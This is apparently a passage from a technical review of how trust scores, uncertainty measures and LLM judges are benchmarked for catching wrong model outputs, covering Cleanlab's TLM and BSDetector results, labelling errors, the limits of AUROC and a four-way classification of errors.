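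The standard version of RAGAS's faithfulness metric gave no score for 83.5% of the FinanceBench answers, 58.9% of the DROP answers and 21.2% of the CovidQA answers. This was usually because the software could not find any statements to check, as many answers were just a number. Goh, Auner and colleagues added a full stop to answers that lacked one and switched to GPT-4o mini, which reduced missing scores to 0.1% or less. On FinanceBench, however, the repaired version was hardly any better at finding errors.

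The relevance metric was mostly useless for detecting wrong answers, because it looks for off-topic answers and modern models' wrong answers are usually on topic. For example, an answer that gives the wrong dollar amount for Kraft Heinz's working capital is still relevant to a question about it.

In 2025, Sardana compared TLM with an ordinary judge and three trained checkers, HHEM, Prometheus 2 and Lynx. TLM and the judge again used GPT-4o mini. Sardana kept the four datasets from the earlier test and added FinQA, which has experts' questions about financial reports that often need arithmetic, and ELI5, which asks the model to explain complicated subjects in simple words.

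| Dataset | Best in the 2024 test | Best in Sardana's test |
|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | TLM | TLM and the judge |
| PubMedQA (medical abstracts) | TLM | Prometheus 2 and TLM |
| CovidQA | TLM | TLM |
| DROP | TLM | TLM |
| FinQA | Not included | TLM and the judge |
| ELI5 | Not included | Prometheus 2 and TLM |

Sardana's test used the same base model as the earlier one and four of the same datasets, so it only partly confirms the earlier test. The new evidence comes from the other two datasets, FinQA and ELI5. TLM shared the lead on both, though no method did very well on ELI5.

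The judge did well on the tasks that needed calculation. It was among the leaders on FinQA and FinanceBench and second on DROP, where none of the trained checkers worked well. Sardana suggests that the financial questions may be too complicated for the checkers but not for GPT-4o mini. Prometheus 2 was better on medical abstracts and simple explanations. A company that answers medical questions could therefore choose a different grader from one that reads accounts.

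Lynx's developers had trained it on data from CovidQA, PubMedQA, DROP and FinanceBench, so Sardana fairly left out its results on those datasets. Lynx's average therefore covers only FinQA and ELI5, and comparing it with the other methods' six-dataset averages would be misleading. HHEM was not among the leaders on any dataset. It checks whether the retrieved text supports an answer, which is a narrower task than deciding whether a calculation is right.

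### Structured outputs

Goh and Mueller's December 2025 test is the most recent of the Cleanlab tests. It used four datasets of structured outputs, which Cleanlab had built because it found many errors in existing ones. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini, and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash) produced the outputs. GPT-4.1 mini did all the scoring, both inside TLM and as the judge.

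TLM had the highest AUROC for whole documents on every dataset and for all five models, by a margin Goh and Mueller describe as substantial. The judge did moderately well. Average token probability, where available, worked well for some models and poorly for others.

The benchmarks also compared how well each method identifies the wrong field within a document. A judge can rate all the fields in a single call or each field in a separate call. Separate calls worked better, probably because the judge had only one value to assess at a time, but they used much more computation because each call had to include the document. TLM beat both approaches and used less computation than separate calls. That saving grows with the number of fields, so it matters more for long forms than for the Brightstone invoice, which has only four.

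Goh and Mueller summarise the results as "25% greater precision/recall" than the alternatives. The figure is hard to interpret because they measured AUROC, which is neither precision nor recall. If it means a relative increase in AUROC, TLM would score about 0.88 where a judge scored 0.70. That would be a large improvement, but it would not mean that TLM catches 25% more errors at a given threshold.

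They also suggest that teams could review only 1 to 5% of cases and automate the rest accurately. An AUROC alone can't support that claim. If a model gets 10% of documents wrong and people review 5%, at least half of the wrong documents go through unreviewed, even with a perfect trust score.

### What the tests held equal

All of these tests gave TLM and the judge the same base model, which is a good way to find out whether sampling and self-reflection get more out of a model than one judging call does. But a company can also choose the model, so it needs to know which combination of model and method works best for its budget.

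TLM makes many calls, for its samples and its self-reflection, while the judge in these tests usually made one. If TLM makes ten calls to a small model, a team could spend roughly the same money on averaging ten separate verdicts from that model, or on one call to a model that costs ten times as much. The Cleanlab tests included neither option. The most similar setup, a judge that made a separate call for each field, beat a judge that made a single call, which suggests that judges also improve with more computation.

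The lack of a strong judge matters most in the structured-output test, where GPT-4.1 mini judged outputs from the much more capable GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and may have missed some of their mistakes. TLM had the same limitation, since its samples also came from GPT-4.1 mini, and it still did better. But in these cases its score was a smaller model's assessment of another model's output, which may work well on forms where most fields are easy to read.

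The 2024 question-answering test included GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, as a judge of its own answers. Its self-evaluation had an average AUROC of 0.59, well below the 0.75 that GPT-4o mini achieved on its own answers. The mistakes a strong model still makes are often ones that it can't recognise, so this result doesn't establish that a stronger judge is no help. The test does not show how well GPT-4o would have judged GPT-4o mini's answers, which is how a company would normally use a stronger judge.

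The effort put into prompts also differed. Sardana used one general prompt for the judge on all six datasets but adapted the Prometheus rubric to each of them. Goh and Mueller used a well-known judging method that other researchers had developed for rating chatbots. The judge might have done better on invoices with a prompt to look up each value in the source document and compare it digit by digit. TLM users don't have to write such prompts, which is an advantage, but a team with an engineer could probably improve the judge in an afternoon.

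### Cleanlab's interest in the results

Cleanlab employees ran the two 2024 tests and the structured-output test. The version of the 2025 study on Cleanlab's website lists Jonas Mueller, a Cleanlab co-founder, as Sardana's co-author. Readers who find the paper through a search could easily mistake it for an outside evaluation.

Cleanlab's articles also make the evidence look broader than it is. The article on the 2024 RAG test refers to "one study" that compared TLM with Lynx, Prometheus 2 and HHEM, and Sardana and Mueller's article refers to "one previous study" that covered DeepEval, G-Eval and RAGAS. Each description matches the other article, so the two appear to cite each other without saying that both involve Cleanlab. Both articles say TLM did universally better. Sardana and Mueller are more careful when they discuss individual datasets, naming TLM as the sole leader on only two of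 the six.

The results may still be right. Sardana and Mueller published their code, excluded Lynx where it had seen the data, and gave HHEM the user's question because that improved its scores. Goh, Auner and colleagues repaired a competitor's software before testing it. These steps make deliberate rigging unlikely. The more likely problem is that a company knows its own product far better than the alternatives, and has less reason to keep looking for a better judge prompt once its product is ahead.

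Cleanlab probably has less of a stake in the results since Handshake bought it and moved the team to training data. According to Northcutt, the sale included the technology for evaluating LLMs. All of the tests above predate the sale.

### Independent tests of BSDetector

Ou, Liang and colleagues at Nanjing University compared 21 uncertainty methods, including BSDetector but not TLM, in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026). They used TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks. They tested four very small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, two from Qwen3 and two from Llama 3.2, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. In one setting the models gave only an answer, and in the other the four small models reasoned step by step first.

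The table averages AUROCs over the four small models in the reasoning setting. Deg is a sampling score from Lin and colleagues that measures how strongly the sampled answers agree. P(True) and stated confidence are self-judgements, and sequence probability is calculated from the token probabilities of a single answer.

| Dataset | BSDetector | Deg | P(True) | Stated confidence | Sequence probability |
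|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| HumanEval | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

On trivia and arithmetic, agreement between samples did far better than any method that used one answer. This is good independent evidence for sampling, at least with small models. On code, no method in the table did much better than guessing.

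The evidence for BSDetector's way of combining agreement with self-reflection is weaker. On GSM8K, BSDetector had the highest AUROC for each of the four models, which fits Chen and Mueller's strong results on arithmetic. On TriviaQA, it was far behind plain agreement. With the larger Llama model, it scored 0.53 and Deg scored 0.86. Chen and Mueller, however, had found that combining agreement with self-reflection clearly beat sampling alone on that dataset.

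That gap is surprisingly wide, because agreement makes up 70% of BSDetector's score. Self-reflection by a 3-billion-parameter model could add a lot of noise, but it seems unlikely to cancel almost all the information in the samples. Ou and colleagues may have implemented the method differently from Chen and Mueller. The result gives reason to doubt that BSDetector works well everywhere, but it isn't strong evidence against TLM, which now compares answers in other ways.

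BSDetector's results on code depend heavily on the model and on whether it reasons first.

| Model | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.45 | Not tested |

The margins of error on these figures are about 0.04 to 0.05, so most of the differences could be chance, but the fall from 0.76 to 0.45 for Qwen3 4B is too large to be. The 0.76 probably came more from self-reflection than from sampling. Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence scored 0.66 and P(True) 0.64, while Deg scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. With reasoning, stated confidence and P(True) both dropped to about 0.54, and BSDetector lost its advantage.

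Agreement is hard to measure for code, because programs that look quite different can do the same thing, and changing one character can break a program. BSDetector uses NLI models, which were trained to compare sentences. Simple token probabilities may be a better starting point for code from stronger models. Chauhan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.77 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using only the probability of the least likely token in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer.

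The results without reasoning need more caution, because the methods do not seem to have scored the same answers. For Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 0.38 for P(True) but between 0.03 and 0.06 for most other methods, which implies only about 4% of their answers were right. Even a perfect ranking could reach only about 0.17 at that accuracy, so P(True) must have scored a set with many more correct answers. Comparing its AUROC with the others therefore partly compares different sets of answers. The results with reasoning show no such gap.

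Of the models in the study, DeepSeek-V3 is the closest to one a company might use. Ou and colleagues ran seven methods on it. All seven compare samples, and only BSDetector adds self-reflection. On GSM8K, BSDetector scored 0.81 and Deg 0.68, so self-reflection may help a capable model's scores a good deal on arithmetic. On TriviaQA, BSDetector was again first, but with only 0.58. They did not test P(True) or stated confidence on DeepSeek-V3, so it is unclear whether self-judgement alone would have done as well.

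The results for the small models suggest that judging improves with size. Within each family, the larger model did about 10% better than the smaller one on P(True) and stated confidence, and 6.6% better on BSDetector. These models have only 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to today's best models. Still, poor self-judgement by a 1-billion-parameter model is weak evidence of how well a frontier model would judge someone else's work.

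*Does the Ranking Hold?* (November 2026) tested whether the more elaborate sampling methods justify their added complexity, using two 3-billion-parameter models on TriviaQA. It did not include BSDetector. For Llama 3.2, a simple count of shared word sequences scored 0.836 and semantic entropy scored 0.691. For Qwen2.5, semantic entropy scored highest at 0.892, but the count of shared word sequences reached 0.873. A score based on the gap between token probabilities reached 0.887 for Qwen2.5 and 0.718 for Llama 3.2.

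Those rankings are very uncertain because, out of 200 questions each, Llama answered only 12 correctly and Qwen only 5. Each AUROC depends on how a method ranked those few correct answers, and the 95% confidence intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. The test gives no good reason to prefer semantic entropy to a word count for short answers, but it is too small to show that they are equally good.

### A comparison that would settle the question

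In a decisive test, every method would score the same fixed set of outputs from a current model, ideally invoices, contracts or support answers from a real application, and people would check the labels. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) lists many studies that used an LLM judge to label answers, including Chen and Mueller's, which also used human checks. If a similar LLM is also tested as a grader, it may look more accurate than it is because it shares the labeller's mistakes.

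Each method would also have the same budget per output. For the price of one call to a frontier judge, the alternatives might be TLM with a small model, the average of several verdicts from that small model, and a trained checker that passes doubtful cases to a stronger judge. A second round with a larger budget could run TLM on the frontier model and give the frontier judge several calls. If TLM still won both rounds, extra computation or weak competing methods would not explain its lead. If a single frontier verdict did as well as TLM, most teams would have little reason to pay for the samples TLM needs.

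The judge would need a carefully written prompt. One fair way to compare the methods is to give the supporters of each the same small graded set and a fixed amount of time to prepare, then test all the methods on outputs that none of the supporters has seen. Liu and colleagues tested gpt-6-sol as a judge on thousands of items, but they compared it with decision models, so their results don't show how it would perform against sampling.

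The test set would have to contain enough errors to compare the methods reliably. With 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a true AUROC of 0.8, the standard error is roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so a method's measured AUROC could easily be off by 0.04. Scoring the same outputs with every method makes the differences somewhat more precise, but detecting a gap of 0.02 probably still requires several hundred errors. The results should include the share of errors caught when people review 5%, 10% and 20% of the outputs, because the ranking of the methods can change between those points, as it did for GPT-4o mini on GSM8K.

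The evaluator should have no commercial stake in the result, which also rules out companies that sell LLM judges. Independent tests have become easier to run since Cleanlab released TLM's code, because a university group or a customer can now run TLM on any model they have access to and count every call.

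## Whether the benchmarks measure error detection correctly

A trust score can rank first on a benchmark because it catches more errors, or because the benchmark mislabels some outputs in a way that favors that score. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the AUROC alone, so it matters how they decide which outputs are right.

For *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Evgenia Ilia and Wilker Aziz of the University of Amsterdam reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and March 2026. In 61 of them (91%), a program or a model labelled answers as correct or incorrect, and only 14 of those 61 (23%) checked the labels against human judgement. The most common labeller was an LLM, used in 26 papers, while 19 papers counted words shared with a reference answer, 14 looked for an exact or near match, and 11 measured similarity of meaning. Some papers used more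 than one method, and even papers with the same method chose different thresholds and prompts.

### Why some labelling errors do more harm than others

Suppose a benchmark contains ten outputs, six of them correct. Its labelling program wrongly rejects two of the correct ones, outputs 5 and 6, because they are long. The two trust scores are sampling agreement and the product of the token probabilities. The product is lower for long answers.

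| Output | Truth | Benchmark label | Agreement | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Right | Right | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Right | Right | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Right | Right | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 (long) | Right | Wrong | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 6 (long) | Right | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 7 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 8 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 9 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.20 | 0.50 |
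| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Agreement's AUROC falls from 0.96 with the true labels to 0.63 with the benchmark's labels, while token probability's rises from 0.67 to 0.92. Two wrong labels reverse the ranking because the program and the token-probability score are both biased against long answers.

If the program had instead rejected two of the six right answers at random, the AUROCs would average 0.81 for agreement and 0.61 for token probability. Both would be closer to 0.5, but agreement's would still be higher.

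Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for labelling errors that are unrelated to the trust score. It simplifies to

Measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of outputs labelled right that really are right, and b is the share of outputs labelled wrong that really are wrong. The last factor depends only on the labels, so it shrinks every score's lead over guessing in the same proportion. With enough data, the ranking of the scores stays the same.

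Random labelling errors distort the measured AUROC more when wrong outputs are rare. Suppose a labeller flips 10% of all labels at random. If half the outputs are right, 10% of those labelled wrong are actually right, and a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. If 90% of the outputs are right, half of those labelled wrong are actually right, and the same true AUROC appears as 0.65.

### What bad labels did to good scores

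Ilia and Aziz tested how much this matters in practice. Two Llama and two Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, answered 100 trivia questions, 100 unambiguous questions from the AmbigQA dataset and 100 ambiguous ones. One person marked every answer, and a second person also marked the answers for two of the 12 combinations of model and question set. They mostly agreed, with Cohen's kappas of 0.88 and 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

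They then computed seven uncertainty measures for the answers: two token-probability scores, entropy over the exact wording, semantic entropy, sampling agreement, P(True) and stated confidence. They ranked the measures by AUROC, first with the human labels and then with labels from various automatic methods. They classed each automatic method as good (F1 above 0.7), medium (0.3 to 0.7) or bad (below 0.3), based on how well it matched the human annotator. The table shows results for the measures that ranked first and last under human labels, averaged over the 12 combinations (11 for medium labels).

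| Labels | AUROC of the best measure | AUROC of the worst measure |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Good automatic | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Medium automatic | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Bad automatic | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When the benchmark labels are bad, the worst measure scores higher than the best one. Even good labels somewhat lower the best measure's score, but they don't lower the worst measure's score.

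Random label errors explain part of this, because they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 and so lower high ones the most. But they can't explain the results for Qwen2.5 7B on trivia, where bad labels lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.82 to 0.71 and raised that of entropy over exact wording from 0.67 to 0.96. A likely reason is that strict matching accepts only answers worded like the reference, and this entropy is low when the model keeps using the same words. The labels and the entropy score would then both depend more on wording than on correctness.

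A labeller's overall accuracy isn't enough to show whether it will rank the measures correctly, either. Among labellers with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking much better than others. Two of the best labellers for Llama 3.1 8B's trivia answers, gpt-5.4-mini and a lenient word-overlap test, had similar F1 scores. But the overlap test's errors seemed to lower the measured performance of stated confidence most, while gpt-5.4-mini's errors seemed to lower that of whole-answer probability more.

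Each AUROC in the study comes from only 100 answers, so any single AUROC could easily be off by 0.1. The models are also small and the answers short. The averages are more reliable, and the pattern held when Ilia and Aziz repeated the analysis on random subsets of the questions.

### Word overlap and answer length

Many studies of uncertainty label answers as right or wrong using ROUGE, a family of measures designed for grading summaries. The usual version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. It then combines the share of the answer's words and the share of the reference's words in that sequence into an F1 score. Researchers often count an answer as right if the F1 is above 0.3.

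If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is the city of Paris", one of the answer's nine words matches. The F1 is 0.2, so the correct answer counts as an error. If the reference is "12 February 1924" and the model answers "12 February 2024", two of the three words match. The F1 is 0.67, so the wrong answer counts as right.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE with human judgement on 200 answers by a Mistral model, each marked by three people. ROUGE flagged 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. GPT-4o mini also flagged 96% of the wrong answers, and 74% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o mini disagreed, so ROUGE's precision on ordinary answers is probably higher.

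They then tested several detection methods with both kinds of label. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three question sets. Perplexity uses token probabilities, while Eigenscore and eRank use the model's internal states.

| Method | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, LLM labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, LLM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
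| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Semantic entropy ranks behind at least one internal-state method for each model under ROUGE, but first for both models under the LLM's labels. Perplexity had the largest single drop, from 0.852 to 0.584, on Mistral's answers to Google search questions. This is a fall of 31%. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower number.

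Much of the difference comes from length. ROUGE gave every answer over 100 tokens an F1 below 0.3, right or wrong, and Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the content of Mistral's answers four times without changing any facts, the AUROC measured with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Santilli and colleagues found the same bias in a larger comparison of seven labelling methods and eight uncertainty measures. A "trust score" based only on the answer's length was competitive with real uncertainty measures under word-overlap labels but came last under LLM labels. The LLM labels matched human judgement best on 450 answers, each marked by four people.

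Answer length can still be real evidence of an error. Using correctness labels from an LLM, Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer. The average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, not much below the 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues asked their models for a single brief sentence, so length may have varied less and been less useful for detecting errors.

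Researchers can also make a method look better, deliberately or not, through their choice of labels. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared 14 methods using labels averaged over several LLM judges, then looked for the labels that suited each method best. The probability of the least likely token ranked in the top three in 12.5% of the tests with the averaged labels and in 50% with the most favourable ones. The share for answer length rose from 31% to 56%.

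Better labels can raise the results as well as lower them. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a word-overlap test marked answers to 790 questions, and an LLM then relabelled them. The share marked correct rose from 25.9% to 54.6%, and the AUROC of the paper's main uncertainty score rose slightly, from 0.571 to 0.599.

### Errors in the datasets themselves

Even a perfect labeller will give wrong labels if the reference answers are wrong. Four of the six datasets in Sardana's test of RAG graders came from HaluBench. According to *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025), HaluBench has 13,867 examples from six sources, labelled by comparing each answer with the original dataset's answer. Sardana excluded the rest of HaluBench because of "prevalent annotation errors", but gave no error rate for the included or excluded parts.

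Structured outputs have the same problem. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, report that every public dataset they examined was full of wrong or inconsistent answers. In one set of financial news, annotators extracted a certain kind of item from one text but not from an equivalent one. Cleanlab released four replacement datasets. Two are new and cover data tables and insurance claims. The other two are repaired versions of older sets about financial news and personal data. For the financial set, Goh and Mueller removed five ambiguous or overlapping fields and merged two others.

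These are the four datasets on which TLM later beat LLM judges. Repairing them was sensible, but Cleanlab found the errors with frontier models and its own software. If people correct only the labels that the software flags, the wrong labels it misses stay in the data. A trust score that relies on similar signals would tend to be high for those labels too, so it would look more accurate than it is. People who had not seen the software's results could measure the problem by checking a random sample of labels.

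The insurance dataset also seems to be very small. The five models' accuracies on it are all multiples of 1/30 for whole documents and 1/120 for fields, which suggests 30 documents with four main fields each. With 10 right outputs and 20 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.09. Testing outputs from five models reduces this error only a little, because all five read the same documents.

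The models' results on the insurance claims are also suspiciously similar. All five got between 75% and 77.5% of the fields right, whereas on the data tables they got between 83% and 96% right. Some fields may be too hard for every model, or part of the answer key may still be wrong or ambiguous.

### Labelling with a reference answer and judging without one

An LLM that labels a benchmark has an easier task than an LLM judge in live use because it is given the reference answer. For example, it only has to compare 1530.50 with 1530.00, while a live judge has to find the right amount in the document. Good agreement between LLM and human labels therefore doesn't show that LLM judges catch errors well in live use.

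When the same model is used to label answers as right or wrong and to estimate uncertainty, the labels and the uncertainty scores can share mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could make the uncertainty method look better than it is, though they expect the effect to be limited because LLM labellers make relatively few mistakes.

Wrong reference answers, by contrast, make good judges look closer to bad ones. Suppose a company was founded in 1978, but the answer key has 1987. If the model answers 1978, the labeller marks it wrong. A live judge that knows the right year accepts the answer, and the benchmark counts this as a missed error. A poor judge that rejects answers at random loses less from mistakes in the key.

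### What AUROC hides

Even with perfect labels, AUROC would be a flawed measure because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers can check only 100, a usable threshold flags at most 100 of the 900 correct outputs, or 11%. AUROC also includes thresholds that flag 50% or 90% of the correct outputs.

A score with a higher AUROC can find far fewer errors when people review only the lowest-scoring outputs. For example, one score for those 1,000 outputs could give its lowest values to 60 wrong outputs and 45 right ones and order the rest at random, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Another could put 540 of the right outputs at the top and order the other 460, including all 100 wrong ones, at random, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. People who review the 105 lowest-scoring outputs would find 60 errors with the first score and about 23 with the second.

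AUROC ignores how rare errors are, and it also depends heavily on chance when there are only a few of them. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested random predictions on data with up to 99 cases of one class for every case of the other. A single run could reach an AUROC of about 0.75 by chance.

The area under the precision-recall curve isn't a simple replacement for AUROC, because its baseline changes with the error rate. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), one method scored 0.73 on this measure, but random scores would have reached about 0.77 because 76.5% of the outputs were wrong. The method's AUROC was 0.37, clearly worse than guessing. The baseline for recall at a fixed review budget or false-alarm rate doesn't change with the error rate. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025), which detects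 machine-written text, reports the share detected at a 5% false-alarm rate alongside AUROC. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detection methods, still uses AUROC as its main measure.

Accuracy-rejection curves avoid some of these problems, but joining their points with straight lines can flatter scores with many ties.

### Which comparisons hold up

Random labelling errors make real leads look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain a large one. Small leads on free-text answers are much less reliable. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that measured AUROC could have a standard deviation of 0.04 when a single LLM labelled the answers, so a gap of 0.02 may disappear with another labeller.

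BSDetector's original results hold up fairly well against the objections about labels, because Chen and Mueller checked the trivia answers by hand and the other answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. So does its lead on arithmetic in the independent test by Ou and colleagues. In Cleanlab's 2024 test of GPT-4o, TLM's large lead on SVAMP and small lead on ARC also come from answers that are easy to mark. The earlier doubts about GPT-4o's GSM8K results remain, as does the objection that the competing judges were weak.

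TLM's results on retrieved documents are less certain because they depend on the parts of HaluBench that Sardana kept. The structured-output results are the least certain because Cleanlab both corrected the labels and sold the trust score that performed best.

In Janiak and colleagues' test, semantic entropy came first only after an LLM had relabelled the answers, so its advantage over some other uncertainty measures does not depend on word-overlap labels. The broader claim that repeated sampling beats signals that need less compute has less support. With human labels, Ilia and Aziz found that sampling agreement was the best measure in three of the 12 combinations, and semantic entropy in none. Stated confidence, P(True) and token-probability scores were each best in three.

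### What a sound test needs

The safest tasks are those where a program can check correctness without interpreting text, such as arithmetic or code with unit tests. Where people have to mark the outputs, they should mark a random sample, including outputs that every method rated highly, and should not see the trust scores while marking.

If hand-marking every output costs too much, LLMs can label the rest. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately for each of several labellers, which use different models and prompts, and averaging the results. Using four labellers roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little further. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the labellers share, so the labelling models should also come from different families than the models that compute the trust scores.

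As a further check, Ilia and Aziz recommend comparing the trust scores' ranking under automatic labels with their ranking under human labels. In their experiments, a small number of human labels was enough to tell good labellers from bad ones. The check has to be repeated for each task and each model that writes the answers. Fiedler shows why, using a judge's accuracy estimates for two models. Correcting both estimates with the same error rates reversed which model looked more accurate, because the judge made different mistakes on each model's answers.

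Every test should include answer length as a baseline. A trust score that can't beat it is of little use, and if length suddenly performs better after the labels are changed, the new labels may be flawed. Researchers can also measure how sensitive a trained checker is to bad labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides a RAG benchmark with clean human labels and four sets of deliberately imperfect ones for training. Some sets imitate the mistakes of LLM judges and human annotators, while another contains random errors for comparison.

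For measuring calibration, simulation can replace labels altogether. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses short memos about invented cases, such as a company that may default on its debt. Dai and colleagues know the rules that generate the outcomes, so they can calculate the exact probability for each memo. If it is 0.123, a model that gives 0.12 is nearly right whether or not the company defaults. Some standard estimates of calibration error were nonzero even for the true probabilities, because each outcome is partly chance. The method does not extend easily to real invoices, since nobody knows the exact probability that a model will misread one.

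## Which errors each kind of score misses

Even with perfect labels, an uncertainty-based score can only find errors that come with uncertainty, and many don't. A model can repeat a wrong answer with full confidence, as in the example that BSDetector scored 0.97. It can also give five different answers that are all acceptable, so disagreement doesn't always indicate an error. A judge can reject a wrong answer only if it has information that the answering model lacked or detects something that model missed.

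### Four kinds of error

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by which scores could have caught them. It classifies each error by whether the model gives the same answer when asked again and whether it gave a high probability to the tokens it wrote. These two distinctions produce four kinds of error, shown here with invented examples.

| Kind | Example | Scores that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
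| Drift | Asked who designed a town hall, the model names a different architect each time, in a sentence where nearly every word has a high probability | Sampling, judge |
| Entrenched | Asked for the capital of Australia, it answers "Sydney" every time with a high probability | Only a judge that knows better |
| Confabulation | Asked when a little-known poet was born, it gives a different year each time, each with a low probability | Sampling, token probabilities, judge |
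| Knotted | Asked for an obscure person's profession, it always answers "politician", but in many wordings that each have a low probability | Token probabilities, judge |

Drift and knotted errors seem contradictory because the model draws its samples from the same probabilities that a token-probability score measures. If it gives the word "politician" a probability of 0.4, it is unlikely to choose that word in every sample. In drift, the samples disagree even though the token-probability score is high. This can happen when the score averages over a long sentence, which hides the model's low confidence in one name. In knotted errors, the samples agree on a wrong fact even though the score is low. This can happen when the wording varies but the meaning doesn't, so the low score may reflect the choice of wording more than any doubt about the fact.

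Chauhan tested the scheme on answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 500 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA, HaluEval, PopQA and SelfAware. HaluEval's questions are designed to test for hallucinations, PopQA's are about people and things of varying fame, and those taken from SelfAware have no known answer. Each answer got 15 scores. Six came from comparing it with five samples, five from token probabilities, and four from judges (the model itself, the other two models and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The table shows the highest AUROC in each group.

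| Questions | Model | Best sampling score | Best token-probability score | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.651 |
| TriviaQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.655 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| HaluEval | Llama-3-8B | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.704 |
| HaluEval | GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.582 | 0.579 |
| HaluEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.571 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
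| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.770 |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.744 |
| PopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.787 | 0.686 | 0.728 |
| SelfAware | Llama-3-8B | 0.587 | 0.502 | 0.578 |
| SelfAware | GPT-4o | 0.499 | 0.483 | 0.528 |
| SelfAware | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.528 |

No kind of score did best everywhere. Judges did best on Llama's answers to the three ordinary question sets, where most of the judges were stronger models than Llama. On the same sets, token-probability scores did best for GPT-4o, while either token probabilities or sampling did best for Gemini, depending on the set. Most of the gaps between scores for GPT-4o and Gemini are within the margins of error.

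The scores catch different errors. Llama got 205 of the TriviaQA questions wrong. At the thresholds Chauhan chose, the best sampling score flagged 142 of these errors and P(True) flagged 147. Only sampling caught 23 of the errors, only P(True) caught 28, and neither caught 35. Flagging an answer when either score is low would catch 170 of the 205. It would also flag 93 of the 295 right answers, compared with 58 for sampling and 64 for P(True).

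P(True) counts as a token-probability score here and is the best such score in seven of the 12 rows, so Chauhan used it to place answers on the second axis in those rows. But P(True) is the model's rating of its own answer, so a "knotted" error in those rows is one where the model repeats an answer but gives it a low P(True).

### How well judges catch repeated errors

According to Chauhan, only a judge with independent training can catch an entrenched error. The best support comes from Llama's PopQA answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. In 72% of the cases where the judge and the sampling score disagreed about a wrong answer, the model had repeated the answer and the judge had caught the error. Entrenched errors made up 23% of the disagreements and knotted errors 49%.

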